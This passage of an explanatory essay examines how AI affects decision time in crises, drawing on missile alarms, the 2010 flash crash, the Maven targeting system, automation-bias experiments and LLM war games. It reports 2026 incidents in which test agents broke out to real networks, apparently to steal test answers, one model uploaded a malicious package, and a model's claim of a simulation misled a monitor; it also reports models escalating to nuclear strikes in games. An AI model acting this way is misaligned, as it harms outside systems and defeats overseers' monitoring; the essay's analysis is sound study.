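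The missile alarms and the shootdowns differed in more than the time available. A nuclear launch needed high-level approval and could have destroyed the country that ordered it, whereas one captain or operator could fire at a plane. The lack of nuclear launches therefore doesn't show that short deadlines are harmless. The two shootdowns also don't show how often short deadlines lead to disaster, because people investigate shootdowns at length but seldom hear about the many times someone held fire. The day before the *Vincennes* fired, for example, another American cruiser warned away an Iranian F-14.

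Eight missile episodes without a launch are also too few to rule out a high risk. If each of the eight, from June 1978 to March 2022, had a 31 percent chance of ending in a launch, the chance that all eight would end safely would be 0.69⁸, or about 5 percent. By the usual statistical standard, then, the record only just excludes a risk of nearly one in three per alarm. The details of the American cases suggest that the real risk was much lower, because the officers quickly found good evidence against an attack. But that reasoning would not apply to an alarm that left no time for a second check.

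## How could AI incidents and automated responses shorten decision time?

AI doesn't change the roughly half an hour a missile needs to cross an ocean, but it could shorten the time before a cyberattack does harm, which depends mostly on how fast the attacker works. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little or no human help, can work faster than people and don't stop at night. Network defenders can also use AI, and may find out sooner what is happening.

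One of the best-documented intrusions run by AI was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents in the test got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the test's answers. OpenAI found that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of machines.

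Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from a period of four and a half days, according to a timeline quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is one action every 22 seconds on average. Unnamed sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) estimated that a human hacker would have needed weeks.

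Some AI incidents are deliberate attacks. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to target about thirty organizations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude's output included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its results. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a September 2026 case in which a suspected criminal used a set of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours.

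Human criminals were already fast, though. The security company CrowdStrike calculated that in 2024 they took 48 minutes on average to move from the first machine they entered to another. Reaching a second machine is a smaller step than taking over several clusters, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 13 hours at Hugging Face. But it suggests that defenders were short of time before AI agents arrived.

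### An invented attack on a power grid

Suppose an intruder gets into the network that controls a small country's electricity grid, and will eventually be able to black out the capital. The energy minister can prevent this by ordering the grid company to disconnect the network and run its substations by hand. That would leave several towns without power for days, so she wants to be sure the threat is real. Her decision window is the time she has left to decide after subtracting the time the other steps take. The numbers below are invented and in hours.

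| | Human attacker, human analysts | AI attacker, human analysts | AI attacker, analysts with AI | The same, with decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time before harm | 72 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Detection | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Verification | 12 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Communication | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Carrying out the order | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Decision window** | **34** | **−14** | **13** | **1** |

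If only the attacker has AI, the order takes effect 14 hours after the blackout, even if the minister decides instantly. If the analysts have AI as well, she has 13 hours to decide. If only the analysts have it, she has 72 − 11 = 61 hours, far more than she had before anyone used AI.

Some evidence supports the shorter detection and verification times. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credited AI with flagging the intrusion by connecting signals that were hard to tell from everyday noise. Its staff then used AI agents to go through the attacker's log in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

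AI can also slow verification, as in the last column. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity, and the attacking agents had encrypted much of what they sent. At first its staff couldn't use the best commercial models to read the log, because those models' safeguards blocked requests full of real attack commands. They switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. The minister might also have to deal with a recording in which a foreign general seems to take credit for the attack. Someone would have to find out whether it was fake, and proving that it was could take longer than it took to make.

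AI does much less to speed up communication and carrying out the order. In the third column, the minister can't use eleven of the hours before the blackout to think, and these two steps take up six of them. She may be asleep or on a plane, and engineers have to drive to the substations. The agents spread through Hugging Face over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that reaching someone had been part of the delay.

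The minister may also use less time than she has. Suppose an adviser tells her that the neighboring country plans its attacks with AI and could follow the blackout with an air strike within the hour. If he is wrong, she still has 13 hours, but she will probably act as if she had one. Felt time pressure of this kind leads people to decide before they have to. The neighboring government may hear the same warning about her country, and then both will hurry to match a speed that neither has seen the other reach.

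### When two systems respond to each other

A leader might decide that people react too slowly and let software respond to attacks on its own. If a neighboring country does the same, the two systems can respond to each other many times before anyone checks what is happening.

A harmless case shows how this works. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. The second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Either rule is sensible alone, but together they multiplied the price in every round by:

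0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book would reach $23.7 million, about the real book's peak price, after 52 rounds. The programs seem to have updated their prices about once a day, which left weeks for someone to step in. At one round per second, the same rise would take less than a minute. The programs would complete 600 rounds in the ten minutes a person might need to notice the problem, understand it and find out how to stop them.

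A more serious example is the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the two federal market regulators reconstructed it that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

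Trading firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program sold more when trading was heavy, so this activity made it sell faster just as real buyers were disappearing.

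At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Its price steadied and then began to recover. People had almost no part in stopping the fall, which one set of automatic rules had driven and another interrupted. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and a few sold for a penny.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, uses the flash crash in his 2018 book *Army of None* to warn of a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a conflict faster than commanders can control it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the American research institute RAND, offers a little support for this. It describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. But the players were imagining how future weapons would behave, so the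 game is evidence about what experts find plausible.

The analogy with the market is weak in three ways. The exchange had the authority to pause all its traders at once for five seconds, but no one has that authority over two armies. A trader who suspects a malfunction can switch off the program and lose some money, while a commander who does so may lose ships. The exchanges also cancelled many of the most absurd trades afterwards, which is impossible with a missile strike.

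These differences would make a military version worse, but others make it less likely. Shares trade in a fraction of a second, while planes and troops take hours to move, and people still give most of the orders. Two cyber defenses could respond to each other as fast as trading programs do, but only if both governments had allowed them to strike back without human approval. Prices in 2010 also fell because thousands of programs traded in one market under the same rules, and two rival armed forces have far fewer connections of that kind.

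Escalation can also get out of control when it unfolds more slowly, so a pause helps only if leaders are willing to use it to change course. In 1914, mobilizations triggered one another over several days, and leaders still failed to stop them.

Finding out who started an automated exchange may take much longer than the exchange itself. American prosecutors did not charge a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that contributed to the 2010 flash crash until 2015. He pleaded guilty the next year. How much he or the fund contributed to the crash is still disputed.

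### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. In November 2026, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

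One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each, while fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes. We therefore can't tell from the total how long anyone thought about a particular building. Planners may also have checked some of the targets long before the war.

One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. American officials told the press that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what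 part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If the main cause was an old record, more time to decide might not have saved the school, because an officer could have studied the same record for an hour and still approved the target. Someone needed to get a newer picture of the building or listen to the people giving the warnings. Speed may still have contributed, because a force that strikes 1,000 targets a day has to keep the records for all of them up to date.

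Little of any pressure on these officers came from an Iranian deadline. The United States and Israel had begun the war and could largely choose how many targets to strike on a given day. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, a plane was approaching and the captain believed he could lose his ship if he waited. Software that makes a faster pace possible can lead commanders to adopt that pace even when the enemy isn't forcing them to.

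### The test incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents got out of a test, and over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during hacking exercises. All three had used the same outside firm, Irregular, to run the tests. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies on a closed network, but someone had left that network connected to the internet.

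| Company | Models entered outside systems | Someone noticed | Traced to the company's models | Company told the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | About 13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth | January | August | August | September |
| Google, three incidents | May | By late July | By late July | 18 September |
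| Meta | Before August | By early August | By early August | 5 August |

In the incidents Anthropic found in its cybersecurity evaluations, the problem was slow discovery, not a short decision window. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had made a public disclosure. Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations. The company could at first reach only two of them, and neither had detected anything. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

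Each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an engineer watching the logs live would have had time to see that a model was on the real internet, ask a colleague and stop the run. Anthropic admitted that this kind of monitoring would have helped.

In one fast-moving incident, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, before PyPI's security software removed it. This automated response limited the damage before anyone at Anthropic knew there was a problem.

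OpenAI staff received warnings but misjudged them. When a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, the staff on duty traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop. After another alert on 5 July, they took the affected server offline, but the hacking tests resumed two days later. Agents had already been probing Hugging Face in May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

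OpenAI acknowledged that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. Its staff assumed a harmless explanation rather than the worst case because they expected strange behavior in a hacking test, much as NORAD's officers expected false alarms. They were wrong this time, and they had two weeks between the first of those alerts and the break-in, so time pressure does little to explain the mistake.

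At Google, by contrast, about seven weeks of the delay were a choice. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had found out about them. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Google had judged that the incidents didn't warrant disclosure, because its model had done no harm and had stopped once it identified the companies as real.

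Less is public about Meta's incident. The company confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it happened and was linked to Irregular. In a letter two days after the disclosure reported in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and urged federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in that incident had deliberately given the model internet access.

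### Did anyone suspect a hostile state?

For several days in July, Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it but not whose it was. It told law enforcement agencies and, on 16 July, the public. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe. According to people quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), the FBI was investigating before OpenAI noticed that its own agents had carried out the attack.

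No government is publicly known to have suspected a hostile state in this or any of the other test incidents, but such a suspicion would not have been absurd. Anthropic had blamed a Chinese group for an AI-run espionage campaign eight months earlier, and an official who remembered that might well have suspected China first. Schneier asked readers to imagine that the agent had been a Chinese company's model, and thought the incident would then have been an international crisis.

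OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the breach to OpenAI's models by combining evidence that each company had held separately. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies announced the connection the next day, five days after Hugging Face's first statement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

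Nobody had to retaliate during those days, so there would have been time to correct the wrong answer. If the agents had instead got into a hospital network during a confrontation over Taiwan, a president might have had to respond by evening. The evidence that the attack was an accident would have been on a company's servers, but the company would not yet have checked them.

Even after finding an incident, people can explain it too quickly. In July Anthropic called its cases closer to operational failures, saying its models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, after further experiments, it had changed its view. The model that uploaded the package had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, but when researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, it carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

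Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about what its models believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. The model's stated reasons also misled a new automated monitor, which accepted the claim that nothing was real and raised no alarm when Anthropic tested it on the record of that incident. Investigators with only an evening may have little evidence besides an AI system's own account of what it was doing, and these cases suggest that they should not rely on that account.

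### The case that AI gives leaders more time

Some of the people responsible for missile warning expect AI to give leaders more time to decide. General Glen VanHerck, then the commander of NORAD, argued this in 2021 after military experiments in which software searched existing data for changes that people would probably have missed, such as an unusual number of cars in a parking lot. He said the software could provide warning days ahead, instead of minutes or hours, and give leaders time to move forces or arrange a phone call.

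In their 2019 paper *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green also argued that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and buy time for leaders in a crisis. But they warned that the need to fight at machine speed could lead to unintended escalation.

The incidents of 2026 partly support the idea that AI can give people more time, though some of the investigators' first results were incomplete. Hugging Face's analysis was quick, and Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents within two days. No human team could have read that much so quickly. But the search missed a batch of records that contained the fourth incident, and Anthropic then widened it to about 481 million.

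Leaders also have to use the saved time to think. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make better informed and more timely decisions but must never make the decisions for them. "More timely" could mean that a president thinks for ten more minutes before deciding, or that he decides ten minutes sooner to get ahead of the enemy. Armed forces often want the faster decision. If both sides use AI to decide sooner, each shortens the time the other has before harm occurs, and neither president gains anything.

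Early warnings also tend to rest on weaker evidence. An unusual number of parked cars, for example, could be explained by an invasion or a football match. If an officer at a missile warning center puts the chance of an attack at 2 percent on a quiet night, and the cars are three times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times, seeing them raises her estimate to only about 6 percent. That is far too low to justify a launch, but it is a good reason to point a satellite at the parking lot, and with several days to spare she can wait for the picture.

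## Do AI advisers help or harm judgment under pressure?

A leader with ten minutes to decide may have to follow or ignore software's advice without checking whether it is right. The leader can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment, even when there is good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

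Automation bias can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to do nothing because no alarm went off. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People probably stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, and then miss its rare mistakes. Algorithm aversion can be just as dangerous. For example, the crew of the *Vincennes* believed a shouted report instead of the correct altitude data on their screens.

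### Why a deadline could strengthen either mistake

Suppose the mayor has to decide whether the dam will hold until morning. On yes-or-no questions like this she is right 70 percent of the time, an AI system is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 34 percent of cases:

(0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34

The AI is right in 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or 79 percent, of these disagreements. If the mayor has time to send an engineer who can always settle the matter, she will err only when she and the AI make the same mistake, which happens in 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent, of all cases.

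| What the mayor does | How often she is right |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the AI | 70% |
| Always follows the AI | 90% |
| Sends the engineer whenever they disagree | 97% |

A short deadline leaves the mayor no time to consult the engineer. She can still follow the AI or ignore it, and here she should follow it. People who rely more on AI when rushed are therefore not necessarily biased. They go wrong if they overestimate its accuracy, and in the gravest crises nobody knows how accurate it is. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can measure how often software would recognize one.

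Stress could also lead the mayor to ignore the AI. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of American ambulance crews, cites earlier research suggesting that stress can make people reject correct solutions, put off decisions or rely too heavily on mental shortcuts.

### Experiments with a clock

Experiments with pathologists are among the most useful because the participants are experts and the tasks have right answers. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) asked 28 pathologists to estimate what share of the cells in an image were tumor cells. AI advice improved their overall performance, but it also produced an automation bias rate of 7 percent, counting cases in which a pathologist abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not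 make these cases more frequent, but it did seem to make the pathologists rely more heavily on bad advice.

Researchers often measure this kind of reliance by how far a person moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a pathologist gives to an AI's advice is how far she moves toward its estimate, as a share of the gap between that estimate and her own. If she first says 40 percent, the AI says 60 and she settles on 45, the weight is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that the average weight was higher under time pressure. Without AI, pathologists did markedly worse when hurried, but the decline was less evident when they had its help. They were also reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not it was right, so they showed signs of relying on AI both too much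 and too little.

People may also become less choosy about advice when they are rushed. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists again depended on AI more under time pressure, while their preference for advice close to their own estimate seemed to weaken. The weaker preference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, deadlines make people more likely to accept advice they would normally question, which can help or harm their judgment depending on whether the advice is right.

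People also differ in how they use AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes experiments with logic puzzles in which time pressure changed how people used AI assistance, and a person's tendency to over-rely on AI was a key predictor of how they used it. An adviser who knows how presidents generally use AI may therefore still misjudge how a particular president will use it.

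The effect of extra time on how people use AI advice depends on when they get it, but the findings conflict. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that people were more likely to follow AI suggestions when they had longer to make their final decision. Hou and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less likely to follow advice blindly when they have enough time after receiving it. These findings could both be true, because people with time to check advice can find out that it is right or that it is wrong. To tell whether the extra time helped, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow right and wrong advice.

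*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), a larger experiment, measured how well people did rather than how often they agreed with the machine. Its 393 participants read a set of documents and made a reasoned decision about a realistic situation. Some had a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from the start, some got it only near the end, and some never had it. People did better with the model from the start when time was short, but did better starting without it when they had enough time.

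To apply this result, a leader has to know whether she is really short of time. Stress makes people feel rushed, so a frightened leader with a whole day might turn to the AI at once and lose the benefit of thinking for herself first.

AI advisers also need time to give good advice. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compared a model's fast mode with a slower mode that reasons before it answers. With a 60-second deadline, the slower mode scored 0.123 higher on the study's measure of value. With a 2.1-second deadline, its advantage shrank to 0.005 because only 54.5 percent of its answers arrived in time, compared with 98.8 percent of the fast mode's. A two-second delay wouldn't matter to a president, but the same problem arises if an AI needs an hour to search the intelligence files and the president has to decide in half an hour. The better answer would then arrive too late, and the president would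 have to rely on a quicker one.

### The West Point experiment

A program that estimates tumor cells is very different from one that proposes targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Kahn and colleagues came closer to a military decision by testing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

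Participants saw pictures of planes and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or enemy. They then received advice they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested, and randomized whether the advice was right.

Cadets changed their answers much less often than the public. The rates are 6.5 and 11.6 percent in the paper's text but 14 and 23 percent in its summary tables, though in both the cadets' rate is roughly 60 percent of the public's. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the public did so about equally often in both cases. Neither group treated AI very differently from a human analyst.

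Kahn and colleagues then looked at the easier pictures, where people could check the answer for themselves. The table covers the trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer:

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Both rows show mistakes as a share of all these trials, including trials where that mistake was impossible, so they understate how often people made each mistake when they could. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues concluded that cadets were better calibrated, meaning their trust better matched what the system deserved. The evidence supports this for automation bias, but cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice. Both groups rejected right advice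 far more often than they followed wrong advice.

The cadets were also better at recognizing planes. In practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer, so part of the public's switching may have been sensible. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, which they think may come from the cadets' training. But the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became much more common in between.

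Rejecting the advice was not always a mistake. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser would be right, so its advice carried no information, and anyone who knew this should have ignored it. But participants could judge the adviser only by the description of its testing.

The task involved time pressure but hardly any threat. Cadets volunteered for a survey that took about 12 minutes, in return for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course. The time limits were meant to make the task harder, and the main comparison was between cadets and the public, so the experiment can't show how a deadline affects trust. The results give some reason to hope that military education can reduce automation bias, but frightened officers might behave differently from these cadets.

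### Advisers and war games

People in a group can use AI advice to win an argument as well as to find out what is true. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop held by the European Leadership Network, an association of European political and security figures. Participants, including former military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers, went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the first round, they had only ordinary intelligence and discussion. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added warnings about points where bias might enter.

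Participants treated the AI's output as support when it agreed with their group and tended to disregard it when it didn't. One participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". Few groups described asking what assumptions lay behind the output or how they would notice a mistake in it. Some participants also worried that leaders might take bigger risks if the AI gave a low probability of war that looked precise.

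Trusting an AI mainly when it agrees gives a leader more confidence without better information. An AI given the same intelligence reports as her staff will often repeat their mistakes, so its agreement is weak evidence. Its disagreement would be more useful because it might reveal something the staff had missed, but the groups tended to ignore it.

The workshop gives some reason to suspect this problem but little evidence of how common it is. Pogrebna and Paul mostly report what participants said about themselves and about how real leaders might behave. They give no count of how often groups accepted or rejected advice. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so participants could have changed their behavior simply because they had already seen the crisis.

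Players were more suspicious of the AI in another war game, about a crisis over Taiwan, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted in 2024. The players acting as leaders put off decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. That is a good way to avoid automation bias, and the delay would do little harm if leaders had days to decide. In a missile alert, though, asking two questions about the AI's reasoning might use up all the time available.

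### Games between AI models

Other studies put AI models in the leaders' place. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarizes two from 2024 that the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider co-wrote. In one, several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The other compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior changed a great deal when the researchers framed the situation differently.

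The choice of model also matters. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises run with three older models. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. A score for how much civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, ran the simulation that bears most directly on deadlines. (He is not the Payne who compared decision rules.) GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. They had 30 actions to choose from. The models saw only descriptions, but Payne gave each action a score:

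| Score | Action |
| --- | --- |
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| 0 | Return all forces to where they were before the crisis |
| 100 | Fight an all-out conventional war |
| 175 | Move battlefield nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Carry out several battlefield nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Give a final warning before a strategic strike |
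| 1000 | Attack the enemy's capital and population centers |

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the models knew it, although half of these games ended in a decisive win well before the deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Leaving out the games in which a model played itself, the wins were:

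| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The scores on Payne's scale rank the actions, but the gaps between scores have no natural meaning, so 900 is not five times as violent as 175. No available action scores 900, which is the midpoint between threatening cities (850) and a final warning (950). Both score higher than using several battlefield weapons, so a high peak can mean a grave threat instead of an attack.

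Some of the highest scores were accidents. Whenever a model chose an action scoring 125 or more, the simulation had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. The chance depended on how the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. At 10 percent a turn, a side that took such actions for ten turns would have a 65 percent chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

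GPT-5.2 reached 1000 twice, both times by accident, after choosing 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Counting those two games at the scores it chose lowers the median for its eight deadline games from 900 to about 790, but the rise from 175 is still very large. Gemini was the only model to choose 1000 deliberately.

It is much less clear that the deadline caused the rise, because Payne never ran the same scenario with and without one. The open-ended games were about keeping allies' trust or a rising power challenging a declining one. In one of the deadline scenarios, the models read that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike and that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, and the instructions included the phrase "all options must be considered". A model could well become more aggressive after reading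 this, even with unlimited turns.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadline. His best evidence is probably the mining rights scenario, where GPT-5.2 still peaked at 450 and 725 although nobody's survival was threatened. But the stakes were unusual in that scenario too, because whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything.

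The rules also favored aggression. In each turn, the side that chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, so GPT-5.2 would be expected to win more often once it escalated more. On the last turn, a losing side also had little reason to hold back because, unlike in a real crisis, the game would end before the other side could retaliate.

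These deadlines limited the number of turns but not how long a model could reason in each one, so they were closer to a last chance than to a shortage of time. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, found that turn limits and time limits can have very different effects. They had pairs of AI agents negotiate against a real clock. GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when it was told the deadline only at the start, and in 32 percent when it was told the remaining time every turn. It almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns.

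Sehgal and colleagues kept the negotiation the same but varied what they told the agents about time, a comparison that Payne's games lack. The effects depended on the model and the wording of the reminder. A vague cue that time was running out sometimes worked better than an exact countdown. An adviser built on such a model might give different advice depending on whether an aide typed "urgent" or "we have 40 minutes".

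In the scenario where defeat meant the end of the regime, GPT-5.2 wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", but it also chose several nuclear strikes. A warning about bias in an AI's analysis therefore does not guarantee that its recommendation has avoided that bias.

Newer models have replaced the three Payne tested, as he expected, so his exact figures are a poor guide to what an adviser would recommend now. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published later by the British defense institute RUSI, also used a different method. It describes hundreds of simulated runs of wars involving the United States, China and, in one scenario, Russia. Keay gave his model military doctrine and historical cases, and made it weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose the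 conventional war. Their use was usually limited, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay didn't test deadlines, but his results suggest that the instructions can matter as much as the model.

### Do generated scenarios narrow or widen a leader's view?

Leaders could also use AI to generate scenarios of how a crisis might unfold. Critics fear that detailed, vivid stories of escalation would make unlikely disasters feel likely, especially if leaders see them repeatedly. Language models are trained on writing about war, which contains much more about crises that escalated than about those that did not. If one government raised its alert level because of such scenarios, its rival could see this as hostile and raise its own, and the prediction would seem to come true.

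The officer at the missile warning center shows how much damage this could do. On a quiet night she puts the chance of an attack at 2 percent, and an alarm raises it to 29 percent. Suppose an AI has just shown her 100 scenarios, 30 of which ended in an attack, and she starts to put the chance at 30 percent. The same alarm now raises it to 90 percent. But the 30 scenarios reflect what the model tends to write, and are almost no evidence of what the neighboring country will do tonight.

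The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful. They argue that because AI analysis is detached and unemotional, it could help leaders understand how an adversary sees the crisis and find more room for restraint. This would counter two effects George expected from stress, that leaders see fewer options and believe only the other side can prevent disaster. In July 1914, for example, an adviser who knew how little choice the Tsar's generals had left him might have explained this to the Kaiser.

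Critics doubt that AI can read an adversary's intentions well. In 2025, Iran answered American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognized the restraint, but the critics think an AI might have recorded only another act of aggression. That seems too pessimistic about language models, which can draw on much of the same history and news as the analysts. The harder problem is that an AI's account of an adversary's motives can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

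Payne's games offer some support for the critics. In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. But the models were playing to win, and a leader can ask an AI for something else, such as five ways to back down without humiliation. At the workshop, AI sometimes exposed hidden assumptions or led people to consider more alternatives, and at other times made them more certain of what they already believed. A fair test would give scenarios to only some of the teams facing the same crisis, then compare how many options the teams considered and how likely they thought an attack was, but none of these studies did that.

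Keay thinks AI is most useful for mapping many possible paths, and hopes that analysts will one day examine millions of scenarios. That could help a planning staff in peacetime. A president with ten minutes to decide would have six seconds for each of 100 scenarios, so someone would have to choose three or four to show. If an aide picks the most alarming ones to be safe, the president will see little besides the worst cases, even if most of the 100 ended peacefully.

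## What protects judgment when time is short?

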